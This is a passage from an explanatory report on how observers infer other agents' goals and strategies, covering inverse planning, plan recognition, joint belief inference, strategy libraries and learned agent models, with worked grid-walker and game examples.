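Goal inference is also uncertain about states the agent never visits, though sometimes less so than strategy inference. Skalse and colleagues show that if an agent acts optimally, its rewards in unvisited states can vary greatly but not without limit. The north-east corner might hold a small treat that isn't worth the trip, but not one so large that the walker should have gone there instead. Counting moves gives the observer no information about that corner, but assuming that the walker plans well lets it rule out the large treat.

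Counting works even less well when the agent responds to its whole history. In rock-paper-scissors, each round has nine possible outcomes, so ten rounds have about 3.5 billion possible histories. No observer will see an opponent in each of these even once, so the observer must group some together, perhaps by assuming that the opponent remembers only the last round. If the opponent actually remembers the last two, the estimates will still converge with more data, but to averages over situations that the opponent treats differently.

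### What other agents add

When agents affect one another's rewards, an observer can't infer an agent's goal from its action without assuming what the agent expects the others to do. With the payoffs above, a hunter who thinks the partner will hunt stag with probability p expects 3p from stag and 1 − p from hare, so hare is better if p is below a quarter. A hunter who goes for the hare may therefore care little for venison, or may like it very much but doubt that the partner will hunt stag.

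Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that the agents are in equilibrium, so that each has correct expectations about the rest. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024) show in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* how little this can reveal about the agents' goals. Suppose an observer sees two hunters both go for the stag. This is an equilibrium if each hunter likes the shared stag at least as much as hunting hare while the partner hunts stag. The other payoffs can take any value. Some of the payoffs that fit make stag the best choice whatever the partner does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. Others create a new equilibrium in which one hunts stag and the other hunts hare. A lone agent's optimal strategies all have the same value to it, but two equilibria of the same game can have very different values, and the observer sees only the one the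 agents play.

Softmax choice again provides more information. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, one hunter goes for the stag 78 per cent of the time and the other 89 per cent, the game is symmetric, and the observer knows how sharply each hunter chooses. The observer can then solve two equations to find that a shared stag is worth about 3 more than hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, and a shared hare about 1 more than hunting stag alone. The four payoffs remain unknown.

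Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on softmax choice to leave only one equilibrium. It does for hunters as erratic as these, but if β is 5 for both hunters, the game has one equilibrium in which they nearly always hunt stag and another in which each hunts stag less than 1 per cent of the time. An observer again has to work out which equilibrium the hunters are playing.

Agents with different goals can also behave alike because their choices depend on payoffs averaged over what others do. Suppose a café earns 4 on days when the café next door also opens, because the street fills up, and 0 on days when it doesn't. If the neighbour opens every other day, opening earns 2 on average. A café that earns 2 a day regardless of its neighbour has the same reason to open. If the neighbour starts opening four days in five, the first café's average rises to 3.2 while the second's stays at 2, and the owners'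 behaviour can begin to differ.

In some games, fewer rewards fit the observed behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi show that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a softmax equilibrium determines the reward up to a constant if the reward is a sum of separate terms for the two players' actions. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) also studies zero-sum games. It aims to recover every reward that fits an observed equilibrium, and gives conditions under which only one does.

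In most markets, no such structure is available, so the observer depends on variation in the data. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, distinguish two kinds. Changes in the environment help separate what a firm earns now from what it expects to earn later. Changes in a rival's strategy help separate what the firm earns when the rival enters the market from what it earns when the rival stays out. If nothing restricts how the firm's payoff depends on the rival, neither kind can replace the other. In the smallest case, with two states and two actions for each firm, the observer needs two environments and three rival strategies to recover the payoffs up to a constant.

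Three strategies may still be useless in practice if they are too similar. A rival that enters with probability 0.500, then 0.501, then 0.502 meets the formal requirement, but the differences are too small to measure. Even in the simplest case, with a tenth of the variation, equal precision requires about a hundred times as much data. Liu and Lin checked this against records of US airlines. Southwest was active in 95.4 per cent of the 2,204 route-quarters they used to study its effect on American, so the data rarely showed what American did in its absence. Of the ways American's payoff might depend on Southwest, even the best-measured had an uncertainty range of 52.7 units, compared with 8.9 for the observed behaviour. By their benchmark, closing that gap would take about 35 times as much information.

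Agents may also care about each other's rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, write an agent's reward as

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average of the others' r)

where rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself and λᵢ is its altruism, which is zero for a selfish agent and negative for a spiteful one. A cook who puts a pan in a colleague's way might be trying to help or to get in the way. Watching one group of cooks leaves the rewards open to shaping even if the observer knows every λ. If each cook works in two groups that differ enough, the observer can recover the rewards up to a constant, and not knowing λ adds no further ambiguity. The result assumes that the agents know what the others want and are equally altruistic towards everyone, which suits old colleagues better than strangers. In their experiments, which included a cooking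 game with antisocial chefs, Villin and Dimitrakakis found that getting this wrong can backfire. An agent designed to be altruistic, but working from estimates that mixed up the others' wants with their altruism, could end up acting against them.

An observer that takes part in the game can produce the variation itself. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds, as when rangers choose their patrols and poachers then decide where to hunt. It proves that in some games, a leader that watches the response to only one strategy can't be confident of choosing well, however long it watches. Two reward functions may predict the same response to the current patrol but different responses to another, and the rangers' best patrol may depend on which function is right. Strategy inference has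 the same problem, because nobody has observed how the poachers respond to an untried patrol.

Bergerault and colleagues therefore have the leader vary its strategy to learn more about the follower's reward. If the follower makes softmax choices and its reward is a weighted sum of known features, the guaranteed limit on the leader's loss roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The rangers only need to learn enough about what the poachers want to choose a patrol. If they would choose the same patrol under two reward functions, they don't need to know which one is true.

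## How a model that infers goals is built

Behaviour alone can't single out one reward function, so builders of goal-inferring programs usually supply a short list of candidate goals, and the program selects the one that best fits the behaviour. *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021) includes this list in its definition of the task, in which an observer infers a goal from a set of hypotheses using a model of how the environment works and a sequence of observations. The main designs differ in how they calculate the probability of the observed actions given each goal.

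### Inverse planning, step by step

The most direct design is inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed as an account of how people read one another's movements. It has five steps:

1. List the candidate goals and give each a prior, meaning its probability before any observations.
2. For each goal, use a planner to find the cost of reaching it after each available action.
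3. Turn those costs into action probabilities by softmax choice.
4. Multiply each goal's probability by the probability it gave to the action that the agent took.
5. Rescale the results to total 1.

The observer repeats steps 2 to 5 after every new action. The same method can infer goals other than reaching a place. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) used it for social goals, such as helping another agent up a hill or getting in its way.

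The formula for step 3 is

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β C_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β C_g(s, a′))

where C_g(s, a) is the cost of reaching goal g after action a in state s, and the sum covers every action a′ available there. The minus sign makes cheaper actions more likely, especially when β is high.

For the walker, let β be 1 and let the cost be the number of steps left to the coin after the move. From the start, the walker can go only east or north. After one step east, it can go east, north or west.

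| Move | Goal | Steps left after east | Steps left after each other move | Probability of east |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | 2 | 4 | e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴) = 0.881 |
| First | Blue | 4 | 2 | e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²) = 0.119 |
| Second | Red | 1 | 3 | e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 2e⁻³) = 0.787 |
| Second | Blue | 5 | 3 | e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + 2e⁻³) = 0.063 |

If the observer starts with even odds, its belief in red after each step is:

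After the first step: (0.5 × 0.881) / (0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.119) = 0.881

After the second: (0.881 × 0.787) / (0.881 × 0.787 + 0.119 × 0.063) = 0.989

The observer can now predict the next move by averaging over the goals. The walker will go east again with probability 0.989 × 0.787 + 0.011 × 0.063, or about 0.78. The observer is nearly certain of the goal but less certain of the move, because a softmax walker with β = 1 often makes mistakes.

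The result depends a good deal on β. With β at 0.1, which describes a walker that barely cares about distance, the same two steps would have raised the observer's belief in red only to 0.61.

Baker and colleagues tested the method on 16 people, who watched animated "aliens" move through mazes and rated which of three marked goals each was heading for. The model's probabilities followed the ratings closely. In some mazes, the alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it. People then rated the goal that the gap led to as less likely, and the model gave it a lower probability, because its planner would have sent an alien with that goal through the gap. The experiment supports inverse planning as a description of human judgement, but whether the method finds the right goal depends on how well the planner describes the agent.

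### Plan recognition as planning

Inverse planning needs a cost for every action in every state the agent passes through. In a large problem, such as a warehouse with hundreds of possible actions, that is a lot to compute. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, showed how to get by with two costs per goal:

Δ(g, O) = (cost of the cheapest plan for g that includes the observed actions O) − (cost of the cheapest plan for g that doesn't)

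P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

If Δ is negative, an agent with goal g saves effort by doing what the observer saw. If it is positive, the agent has gone out of its way. For the walker, with β again at 1:

| Observed | Goal | Cheapest plan that includes it | Cheapest plan that doesn't | Δ | P(O \| g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step east | Red | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.881 |
| One step east | Blue | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.119 |
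| Two steps east | Red | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.881 |
| Two steps east | Blue | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.018 |

Starting from even odds, the belief in red is 0.881 after one step and 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.018) = 0.980 after two. Inverse planning gave 0.989. The results differ slightly because inverse planning assigns each move its own probability, while Ramírez and Geffner score the whole sequence at once.

An ordinary planning program can find both costs without modification. Ramírez and Geffner add a marker to the problem description that becomes true only when the agent has carried out all the observed actions in order. They then run the planner twice, once to find the lowest-cost way to reach the goal with the marker true and once to find the lowest-cost way with it false.

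An earlier method kept only the goals for which the observed actions were part of a best possible plan, so one detour could eliminate every goal, including the right one. The newer formula only lowers a goal's probability when the agent takes a detour.

The difference in length between the shortest plan that includes the observations and the shortest plan of all, or the detour, does not always show which goal is more likely. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of an agent that moves up, with three possible goals above it: one straight ahead, one to the left and one to the right. The move lies on a shortest route to all three, so the detour is zero each time. But an agent heading straight up had to make that move, while an agent heading for either of the other goals could have started sideways. Their formula accounts for this difference and favours the goal straight ahead.

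For agents travelling across a map, the simpler comparison usually works as well. Masters and Sardina (2017) prove in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* that the two formulas agree whenever the observed path is longer than it needed to be, and that the simpler one takes less than half the time. They also show that the observer can rank the destinations from the agent's current location alone. The distance already walked is the same for every destination, so the order depends only on how the remaining distance to each one compares with its distance from the start. An airport could therefore work out in advance where a passenger's presence most strongly suggests that they are heading for a particular gate, and watch those places without tracking anyone through the terminal.

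Ramírez and Geffner's method assumes that actions have predictable effects and that both the agent and the observer know the starting situation completely. Its formula compares an optimal plan that includes the observed actions with the best plan that does not, but does not account for how many such plans there are. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one includes the observed actions, the formula gives those actions a probability of 1/2, although 1/4 would be more accurate.

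Computing time remains the main drawback. In one test, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, so each problem needed 40 planner runs, two for each word. When the observer saw half of the agent's actions, a planner that guaranteed optimal plans took about 24 minutes on average, and the true word was always among the top-rated words. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but the true word was among the top-rated in only 54 per cent of cases. A third planner had four minutes to improve on its first plans and was as accurate as the slow one.

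### Inferring goals and beliefs together

So far the walker has known where the coins are. Suppose instead that it can't see a coin's colour until it gets there, and the observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it has the colours the wrong way round. The observer now needs four hypotheses:

| The walker wants | It has the colours | Prior | Probability of two steps east | Belief afterwards |
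|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Right | 0.45 | 0.693 | 0.890 |
| Blue | Right | 0.45 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Red | Wrong way round | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Blue | Wrong way round | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.099 |

The belief in red is now 0.89, compared with 0.989 before. Further steps east cannot raise it above 0.9, because a mistaken walker that wants blue is just as likely to head east. To learn more, the observer has to see what the walker does when it reaches the coin and finds out its colour.

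The general formula appears in Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*:

P(g, b | a) ∝ Σ P(g) P(s₀) P(b₀ | s₀) × Πₜ P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(bₜ | sₜ)

Here g is the goal, b is the series of beliefs the agent held, a is the series of actions it took, and the sum runs over all possible sequences of states. P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) is the same softmax formula, but the planner now computes costs from the state the agent believes it is in. The last two factors describe how actions change the state and what the agent believes after seeing the result.

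Because the formula includes the state of the world, an observer can also use it to learn things that only the other agent knows. Ying and colleagues built a treasure hunt in which players needed an amulet from one of several wizards. They could search for it or pay a little to watch another player who already knew which wizard had it. An observer who had worked out that player's goal could infer where the amulet was as soon as the player turned towards one wizard. The number of steps people chose to watch correlated at 0.83 with the number recommended by Ying and colleagues' model.

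*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives an example where ignoring beliefs leads an observer to infer the wrong goal. A student leaves his office for lunch and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building to a second parking spot, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. An observer who assumes he knew which trucks were there would struggle to explain why he walked to the second spot and back. Both the people who watched the walk and the paper's model concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find the Mexican truck, which hadn't come that day.

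Across 73 such scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.91 for what the student wanted and 0.78 for what he had believed. A version that assumed he knew everything had correlations of 0.72 for wants and roughly zero for beliefs, so leaving beliefs out made the estimates of his wants worse too. A set of simple movement cues, such as whether he was walking towards a truck, did as well as the full model on beliefs but reached only 0.62 on wants.

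The drawback is that the model has to consider many combinations of goals and beliefs. In a second experiment, the observer couldn't see the food carts, so the model had to plan for each of 24 possible arrangements of carts and opening times, and for each belief the agent might have started with.

### Recognisers trained on labelled intentions

A program that has to act several times a second may not have time to compute a plan for every hypothesis about the goal. Its designers can do most of the computation in advance by training a neural network on behaviour with known goals. At run time, the network maps observed behaviour directly to a probability for each goal.

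*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent designed for "zero-shot coordination", which means working with partners it has never met. The agent plays *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks make and deliver soup together. Both cooks have the same final goal, so an observer gains nothing by inferring it. The agent's network instead predicts which of 44 intentions (subgoals, in this report's terms) the partner currently has, such as picking up an onion from the pile or dropping one in the pot.

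The labels come from the game itself. If c is 1 when the partner has a given intention and 0 when it doesn't, and ĉ is the probability that the network gave it, the training penalty is

−[c log ĉ + (1 − c) log(1 − ĉ)]

If the partner is going for an onion, for example, the penalty is about 0.11 if the network gave that goal a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gave it 0.1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. The network has no planner and no built-in account of how a sensible cook would behave.

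Ni and colleagues use these predictions to choose a way of playing:

1. They train ten practice partners and group together those that play well with one another's teammates.
2. For each group, they train a specialist agent that cooperates with its members.
3. They train one intention network on each group's behaviour, and another on the behaviour of all the groups.
4. During a game, they compare each group's network with the general one. The group whose predictions have been closest so far supplies the specialist.

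The system thus infers subgoals to decide which kind of strategy the partner has. It matched or beat a single agent trained with all ten partners in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. The choice of labels made little difference to average scores, which were similar with 44, 11 or 6 intentions, and even when the network predicted which of six basic actions the partner would take. Intention labels did slightly better than basic actions, and longer lists did slightly better than shorter ones. Ni and colleagues warn that too coarse a list could lump different strategies together.

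A trained network can replace the planner, but it still relies on the planner's assumptions. For example, a network that has seen only efficient cooks has in effect learned that cooks are efficient. *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that methods trained on recorded action sequences often need a lot of data and assume that the recorded agents behaved optimally, or at least rationally. Deep networks also tend to do badly in situations unlike those in their training data. The survey describes a compromise that uses reinforcement learning to work out beforehand how good each action is for each goal, so that at run time the observer only has to check which goal's values best match the observed actions.

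### What each design needs

| Design | Hypotheses | Model of the environment | Assumed rationality | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning | A list of goals with priors | Effects and costs of actions | Softmax choice with a chosen β | Costs of all available actions, for every goal |
| Plan recognition as planning | A list of goals with priors | Effects and costs of actions, and a known starting situation | A chosen β, with only the cheapest plans counted | Two planner runs per goal, repeated after each new observation |
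| Joint inference | Every combination of goal and belief, with priors | The same, plus what the agent can see | Softmax choice and sensible updating of beliefs | Planning for every combination |
| Trained recogniser | A fixed set of labels | None at run time, but recordings or a simulator for training | Whatever the agents in the training data did | Long training, then very little |

An agent that already has its own strategy can save some of this effort by using that strategy as the planner, as Raileanu and colleagues' agent does.

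### When the true goal is not on the list

Amado and colleagues note that most methods assume the true goal is among the candidates. Suppose it isn't. A green coin lies in the north-east corner of the walker's grid, and the observer, who doesn't know about it, lists only red and blue. The walker takes a shortest route to the green coin: two steps east, three north and one east. With β at 1, the observer's belief in red goes like this:

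| Step | East | East | North | North | North | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in red | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

The observer first gives red almost all the probability, then gives blue the higher probability, and finally gives red the higher probability again as the walker picks up a coin that was never on the list. It can never conclude "neither", because step 5 of the method divides all the probability among the listed goals.

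The probabilities before rescaling do show that both goals fit the path poorly. A walker that wants red would take this exact path with probability 0.00012, and one that wants blue with probability 0.00007. A walker that chose among its available moves at random would take it with probability 0.0012, about nine times the figure for red. If the observer included "moves at random" as a third hypothesis, with the same prior as the others, it would give that hypothesis a probability of 0.86. If the third hypothesis were the green coin instead, it would get 0.99. The poor fit shows only late in the walk, though. After two steps, the path was still about four times as probable for a walker that wants red as for one moving at random.

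If the observer can also adjust β, it may explain away the misfit by deciding that the agent is erratic. Baker and colleagues' 2009 paper describes a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. A model that allows her only one fixed goal can explain this only as noise. The researchers therefore tried two richer models, one in which goals can change and another in which the agent can have a subgoal on the way, such as posting a letter. The model with changing goals matched people's judgements best in the experiment with the aliens. Richer models still need a list of possible goals. The food-truck model could infer a wish for Mexican food only because its builders had included the Mexican truck among the possibilities, even on days when it was absent.

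### Using a language model to propose the hypotheses

Lists of possible goals are short partly because somebody has to write them, along with the rest of the model. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) write in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* that every probabilistic model of this kind so far describes one particular agent in one particular task, such as a student choosing between food trucks. They study memo, a programming language which has built-in words such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses" so that researchers can write a new model quickly.

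*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to build the model of the characters in a story, then answers questions about what they want or believe. The language model first picks out the observable facts, including what each character did, and selects the hidden quantities that matter. It then proposes a few possible values for each quantity, drops the implausible ones and estimates the probabilities that link them, such as how likely someone with a given goal and belief is to act as the character did. The system combines these estimates using Bayes' rule, as in the food-truck model.

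AutoToM starts with a small model and expands it only if the answer is too uncertain. It scores each model by

U = −H − α × (number of hidden quantities)

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the answer is certain, and α sets a small charge for complexity. In one story, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey damages them while she isn't looking, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. Does she believe they are fresh? The first model left out her goal and what she did, and gave each answer a probability of 0.5. H was therefore 0.693 and, with a complexity charge of 0.04, U was −0.733. AutoToM then added her goal and her action, since a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't use roses that she knew were damaged. If new quantities don't help enough, the system looks further back in the story.

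AutoToM, using GPT-4o as its language model, averaged 80.9 per cent on five sets of test questions, compared with 63.4 per cent when GPT-4o answered directly. When people specified the model structures by hand, the system scored 82.7 per cent, so automating that step lowered the score by only 1.8 percentage points. GPT-4o is now old, and the gap may be different for current models.

Zhang and colleagues report that the language model sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are alike, or leaves out a quantity that matters. The score U doesn't reliably catch these mistakes, because it is higher for confident answers whether or not they are right. The observer whose model left out the green coin gave red a probability of 99 per cent after two steps. The entropy of its probabilities was only about 0.06, so a system that expands its model only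 when uncertainty is high probably wouldn't have looked for another coin.

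## How a model that infers strategies is built

An observer that only predicts the walker's moves needs a record of what the walker did in each situation and a way to turn that record into probabilities. It doesn't need a list of coins, so it can't leave one out. The simplest designs keep the record almost as it is, while more complex ones search for a compact rule that could have produced it.

### Counting actions

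The simplest model is the table of action counts introduced earlier, which the observer updates after every move. Adding an imaginary prior count of 1 for each action gives the prediction

P(a | s) = (N(s, a) + 1) / (N(s) + M(s))

where N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in situation s, N(s) is the number of moves seen from s and M(s) is the number of actions available there. Without the prior counts, a single step east would make the observer certain that the walker always goes east from that cell.

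The walker can leave its corner in two ways, so one step east puts the probability of east next time at (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 2/3. After both steps, the observer predicts:

| Cell | Moves seen from it | East | North | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting corner | One, east | 2/3 | 1/3 | not possible |
| One cell east | One, east | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two cells east (current position) | None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

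The last row contains only imaginary counts because the walker has never left that cell. The walker is now next to the red coin, and inverse planning gave a probability of 0.78 that it would step east again. The counts give a probability of one third, the same as for north or west. They are just as uninformative about every other cell the walker has not left.

The prior counts needn't be equal. Albrecht and Stone describe a poker program by Ganzfried and Sandholm that first computes an equilibrium of the game and predicts that the opponent will follow it. The program then shifts its predictions towards the opponent's observed behaviour as play goes on. It therefore has a reasonable model in the first few hands, when it has counted hardly any of the opponent's actions.

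The table grows quickly with the amount of history the agent responds to. If the agent responds to its last n observations, and each can take m values, the observer may need mⁿ sets of counts. A round of rock-paper-scissors has 9 possible pairs of moves, so the observer needs 9 sets for an opponent that remembers one round, 81 for two rounds and 729 for three. If the observer assumes too long a memory, most of the sets stay empty. Assuming too short a memory causes the averaging problem described earlier. A method by Chakraborty and Stone keeps counts for several memory lengths and uses the shortest one whose predictions stay close to those of the longest.

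The observer can predict what an agent will do in a new situation from what it did in similar ones. In simulated robot soccer, for example, it might look up past moments when the ball and the players were in nearly the same positions. The predictions depend heavily on the definition of "similar", which the modeler has to choose. In inverse planning, the assumed goal connects what the walker does in one cell to what it will do in the next. A model that infers strategies has to rely on the measure of similarity for that connection.

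### Choosing from a library of strategies

Counting starts afresh with every new agent. An observer that already has some idea of how such agents behave can store a library of complete strategies, each with a prior probability, and work out which one it is facing. The bold and cautious card players from earlier were a library of two. The observer updates the probability of each strategy πₖ by Bayes' rule, as before, and averages over the library to predict the next action after a history h:

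P(a | h) = Σₖ P(πₖ | h) × πₖ(a | h)

Suppose the library for the walker contains "mostly east", which goes east with probability 0.8 and divides the rest equally among the other available moves, and "mostly north", which does the same for north. Two steps east have probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 under "mostly east" and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 under "mostly north". If the observer starts with even odds, its belief in "mostly east" rises to 0.97, and the probability of a third step east is 0.97 × 0.8 + 0.03 × 0.1, or about 0.78. Inverse planning gave the same figure, although neither strategy here involves a coin. The observer can predict the next move from a cell the walker has never left because whoever wrote the strategies specified the move probabilities there.

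Albrecht and colleagues use a library of "blackbox" types, each of which is a possible strategy. They note that experts can write the strategies, or programs can generate them from the rules of the game or learn them from past records. They proved that the observer's predictions eventually become correct if the library includes the agent's true strategy, the observer gives that strategy a prior probability above zero, and the agent keeps using it.

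The observer may still never find out which strategy it is facing. In one of their examples, an opponent cooperates for as long as the observer does. When the observer defects, the opponent turns hostile for good with probability 0.1 if it is patient and 0.5 if it is touchy. If it turns hostile at the first defection, the observer's belief that it is touchy rises from 0.5 to 0.83. The belief stays there because both types now behave identically, but the observer's predictions are still correct.

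Multiplying the probabilities of the observed actions can fail when an agent switches strategies. Suppose an agent plays "always A" in some rounds and "always B" in others. Once the observer has seen both actions, each strategy has assigned probability zero to one of them, so both products are zero, and rescaling would mean dividing zero by zero. Albrecht and colleagues also tried adding the probabilities instead. This handles the switching agent, but it can get easier cases wrong. If an agent always plays A, and the library contains "always A" and "A half the time", the sums give the strategies probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 instead of the correct 1 and 0.

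The prior matters even when the library is good. Albrecht and colleagues ran experiments on 78 simple games with libraries of ten strategies that always included the true one. The observer usually identified it within 20 rounds, and often within five. Different priors still led to different long-term payoffs, because they changed the observer's opening moves and the opponent adapted to those moves.

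### When the true strategy is missing

Suppose the card player raises in 60 per cent of hands, but the library contains only the bold player, who raises in 80 per cent, and the cautious one, who raises in 20 per cent. After 12 raises in 20 hands, the record is 4¹² / 4⁸ = 256 times as probable for the bold player as for the cautious one. The observer is more than 99 per cent sure that it faces the bold player, and it expects a raise in 80 per cent of hands. An observer that simply counted raises would have predicted (12 + 1) / (20 + 2), or 59 per cent.

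With more data, the belief settles on the strategy closest to the truth. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σₐ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a))

Here p(a) is the true probability of action a, and q(a) is its probability under the strategy in the library. With natural logarithms, D is about 0.10 for the bold player and 0.38 for the cautious one, so the model comes to favor the bold strategy. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives this result for a finite list of hypotheses, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a version for infinite sets. The 2006 result concerns random samples, so it fits a player who plays each hand independently better than one who reacts to earlier hands.

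As with a missing goal, the observer can't tell from the probabilities that the library is wrong, so they have to check the most probable strategy against the record. A player who raises in 80 per cent of hands has only about a 3 per cent chance of raising 12 times or fewer in 20 hands, so a record of 12 raises is a reason to doubt that strategy. Albrecht and colleagues used this principle in a test for agents whose actions depend on the history. The test samples actions from the hypothesised strategy and rejects the strategy if the real actions' scores differ too much from those of the sampled actions.

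A wrong library does more harm in some tasks than in others. For example, an observer might finish its task as soon as it makes the same move as another agent, which alternates left, right, left, right. If the only strategy in the observer's library is right, left, right, left, it makes the wrong move every time and always expects the next one to succeed. Albrecht and colleagues suggest adding a method that learns during play to the library as one more strategy. Counting how often each move follows the other agent's previous move would work here. As this method's predictions improved, the observer would give it more weight and eventually match the other agent.

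### Learning a controller of unknown size

A library contains only strategies that somebody thought of, recorded or generated in advance. *Bayesian Learning of Other Agents’ Finite Controllers for Interactive POMDPs* (Panella and Gmytrasiewicz, 2016) describes an observer that instead searches through finite state controllers of any size. The growl-counting controller described earlier is a small example. It needs five internal states, or nodes: one for a tied count, one for each side leading by one growl, and one for each side leading by two.

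For each node, the model stores a probability for every action and an arrow to the next node for every combination of action and observation. The growl counter has three actions and two possible observations, so each of its five nodes has six arrows, for a total of 30.

The observer doesn't know how many nodes to allow. A controller with too few can't reproduce the behaviour, while one with enough of them could memorise the whole history and predict nothing new. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz therefore use a nonparametric prior, which puts no upper limit on the size of the model. One can picture it as drawing the arrows one at a time. The next arrow points to

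- an existing node i with probability vᵢ / (V + α)
- a new node with probability α / (V + α)

where vᵢ is the number of arrows that already point to node i, V is the total number of arrows so far, and α sets how readily new nodes appear. Suppose six arrows point to one node, three point to another, and α is 1. The next arrow then goes to the first node with probability 0.6, to the other with probability 0.3 and to a new node with probability 0.1. When α is small, the prior favours small controllers, but a long history can outweigh it if extra nodes make the observed actions more probable. The program also estimates α from the data.

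The program can't calculate the probability of every possible controller, so it uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves at random from one controller to another and spends most of its time on the probable ones. At each step, it picks an arrow and chooses a destination for it, favouring destinations that fit both the prior and the observed actions. Every fiftieth step, it also tests whether to split one node into two or merge two into one. Within each node, it still counts how often the agent took each action. Panella and Gmytrasiewicz ran the program for 5,000 steps and kept 25 controllers from the second half. To plan, the observer uses a probability for each of these controllers and for each node the agent might be in. Together, these give probabilities for the agent's next action.

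They tested this on a two-agent version of the tiger problem (where the true controller had 5 nodes), a chase through a small maze (42 nodes) and a reconnaissance game on a five-by-five grid (36 nodes). When the observer could see everything the agent saw and did, the learned controllers' behaviour converged towards the true behaviour in all three problems. In the tiger problem, 64 observations were enough to come very close, and the learned controllers had the right number of nodes. In the maze, they had fewer than 42 nodes even when they behaved almost exactly like the original. The real agent spent less than 1 per cent of its time in more than half of its nodes, so leaving some out made little difference.

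In a further test, the observer had to infer the agent's actions from noisy observations, so the program also sampled plausible action sequences. This required it to know how the environment worked and what the agent could observe. In all three problems, the observer earned more with the learned controllers than when it assumed random actions or used only the agent's overall action frequencies. In the maze, 256 observations gave it about 90 per cent of the improvement it would have got from knowing the true controller. However, these agents never changed controllers, which made them easier to learn than agents that adapt.

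### Compressing a history into an embedding

A controller needs a separate arrow for every possible observation, which is impractical when observations are positions, distances or messages. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning usually train a neural network instead to compress the history into an embedding, a short vector of numbers. To make the vector informative, they train a second network to predict the other agent's behaviour from it.

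Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a design of this kind called LIAM. Its encoder reads the observer's own observations and actions so far and produces an embedding zₜ. From zₜ alone, a decoder predicts what the other agent is observing at that moment and which action it is taking. Training reduces

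Loss = (1/H) Σₜ [(ôₜ − oₜ)² − log p̂(aₜ | zₜ)]

where H is the length of the episode, oₜ and aₜ are the other agent's real observation and action, and ôₜ and p̂ are the decoder's predictions. The second term is the kind of penalty that Ni and colleagues used for intentions, applied here to actions.

The other agent's data appear only in this loss, so LIAM needs them only during training. After that, the decoder isn't needed, and the encoder runs on what the observer sees and does. The acting network receives the observer's current observation and zₜ. Reward trains this network but not the encoder. The basic network of He and colleagues, by contrast, learns its vector from reward alone.

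In one test game, two agents each have to reach the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They can send each other messages. In one episode, the observer was red but did not know its colour at the start. By the seventh step, its embedding wrongly indicated blue, and it headed for the blue landmark. After sending more messages and seeing how its partner moved in response, it corrected the mistake and turned towards the red landmark. On average, LIAM identified both its own colour and its partner's action more than 90 per cent of the time after ten steps.

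Papoudakis and colleagues tested LIAM in three games, each with ten fixed strategies for the other agents. In all three, its rewards were closer to those of a version given the others' data during play than to those of a network with no explicit model of them. They also trained a network to identify which of the ten strategies it was facing, much like choosing from a library. It did nearly as well as LIAM in the colour game, where different partners used different messages, but worse in the other two, where it couldn't tell the strategies apart. If the other agent's actions don't affect anything the observer can see, LIAM's embedding can only represent an average of the possible behaviours.

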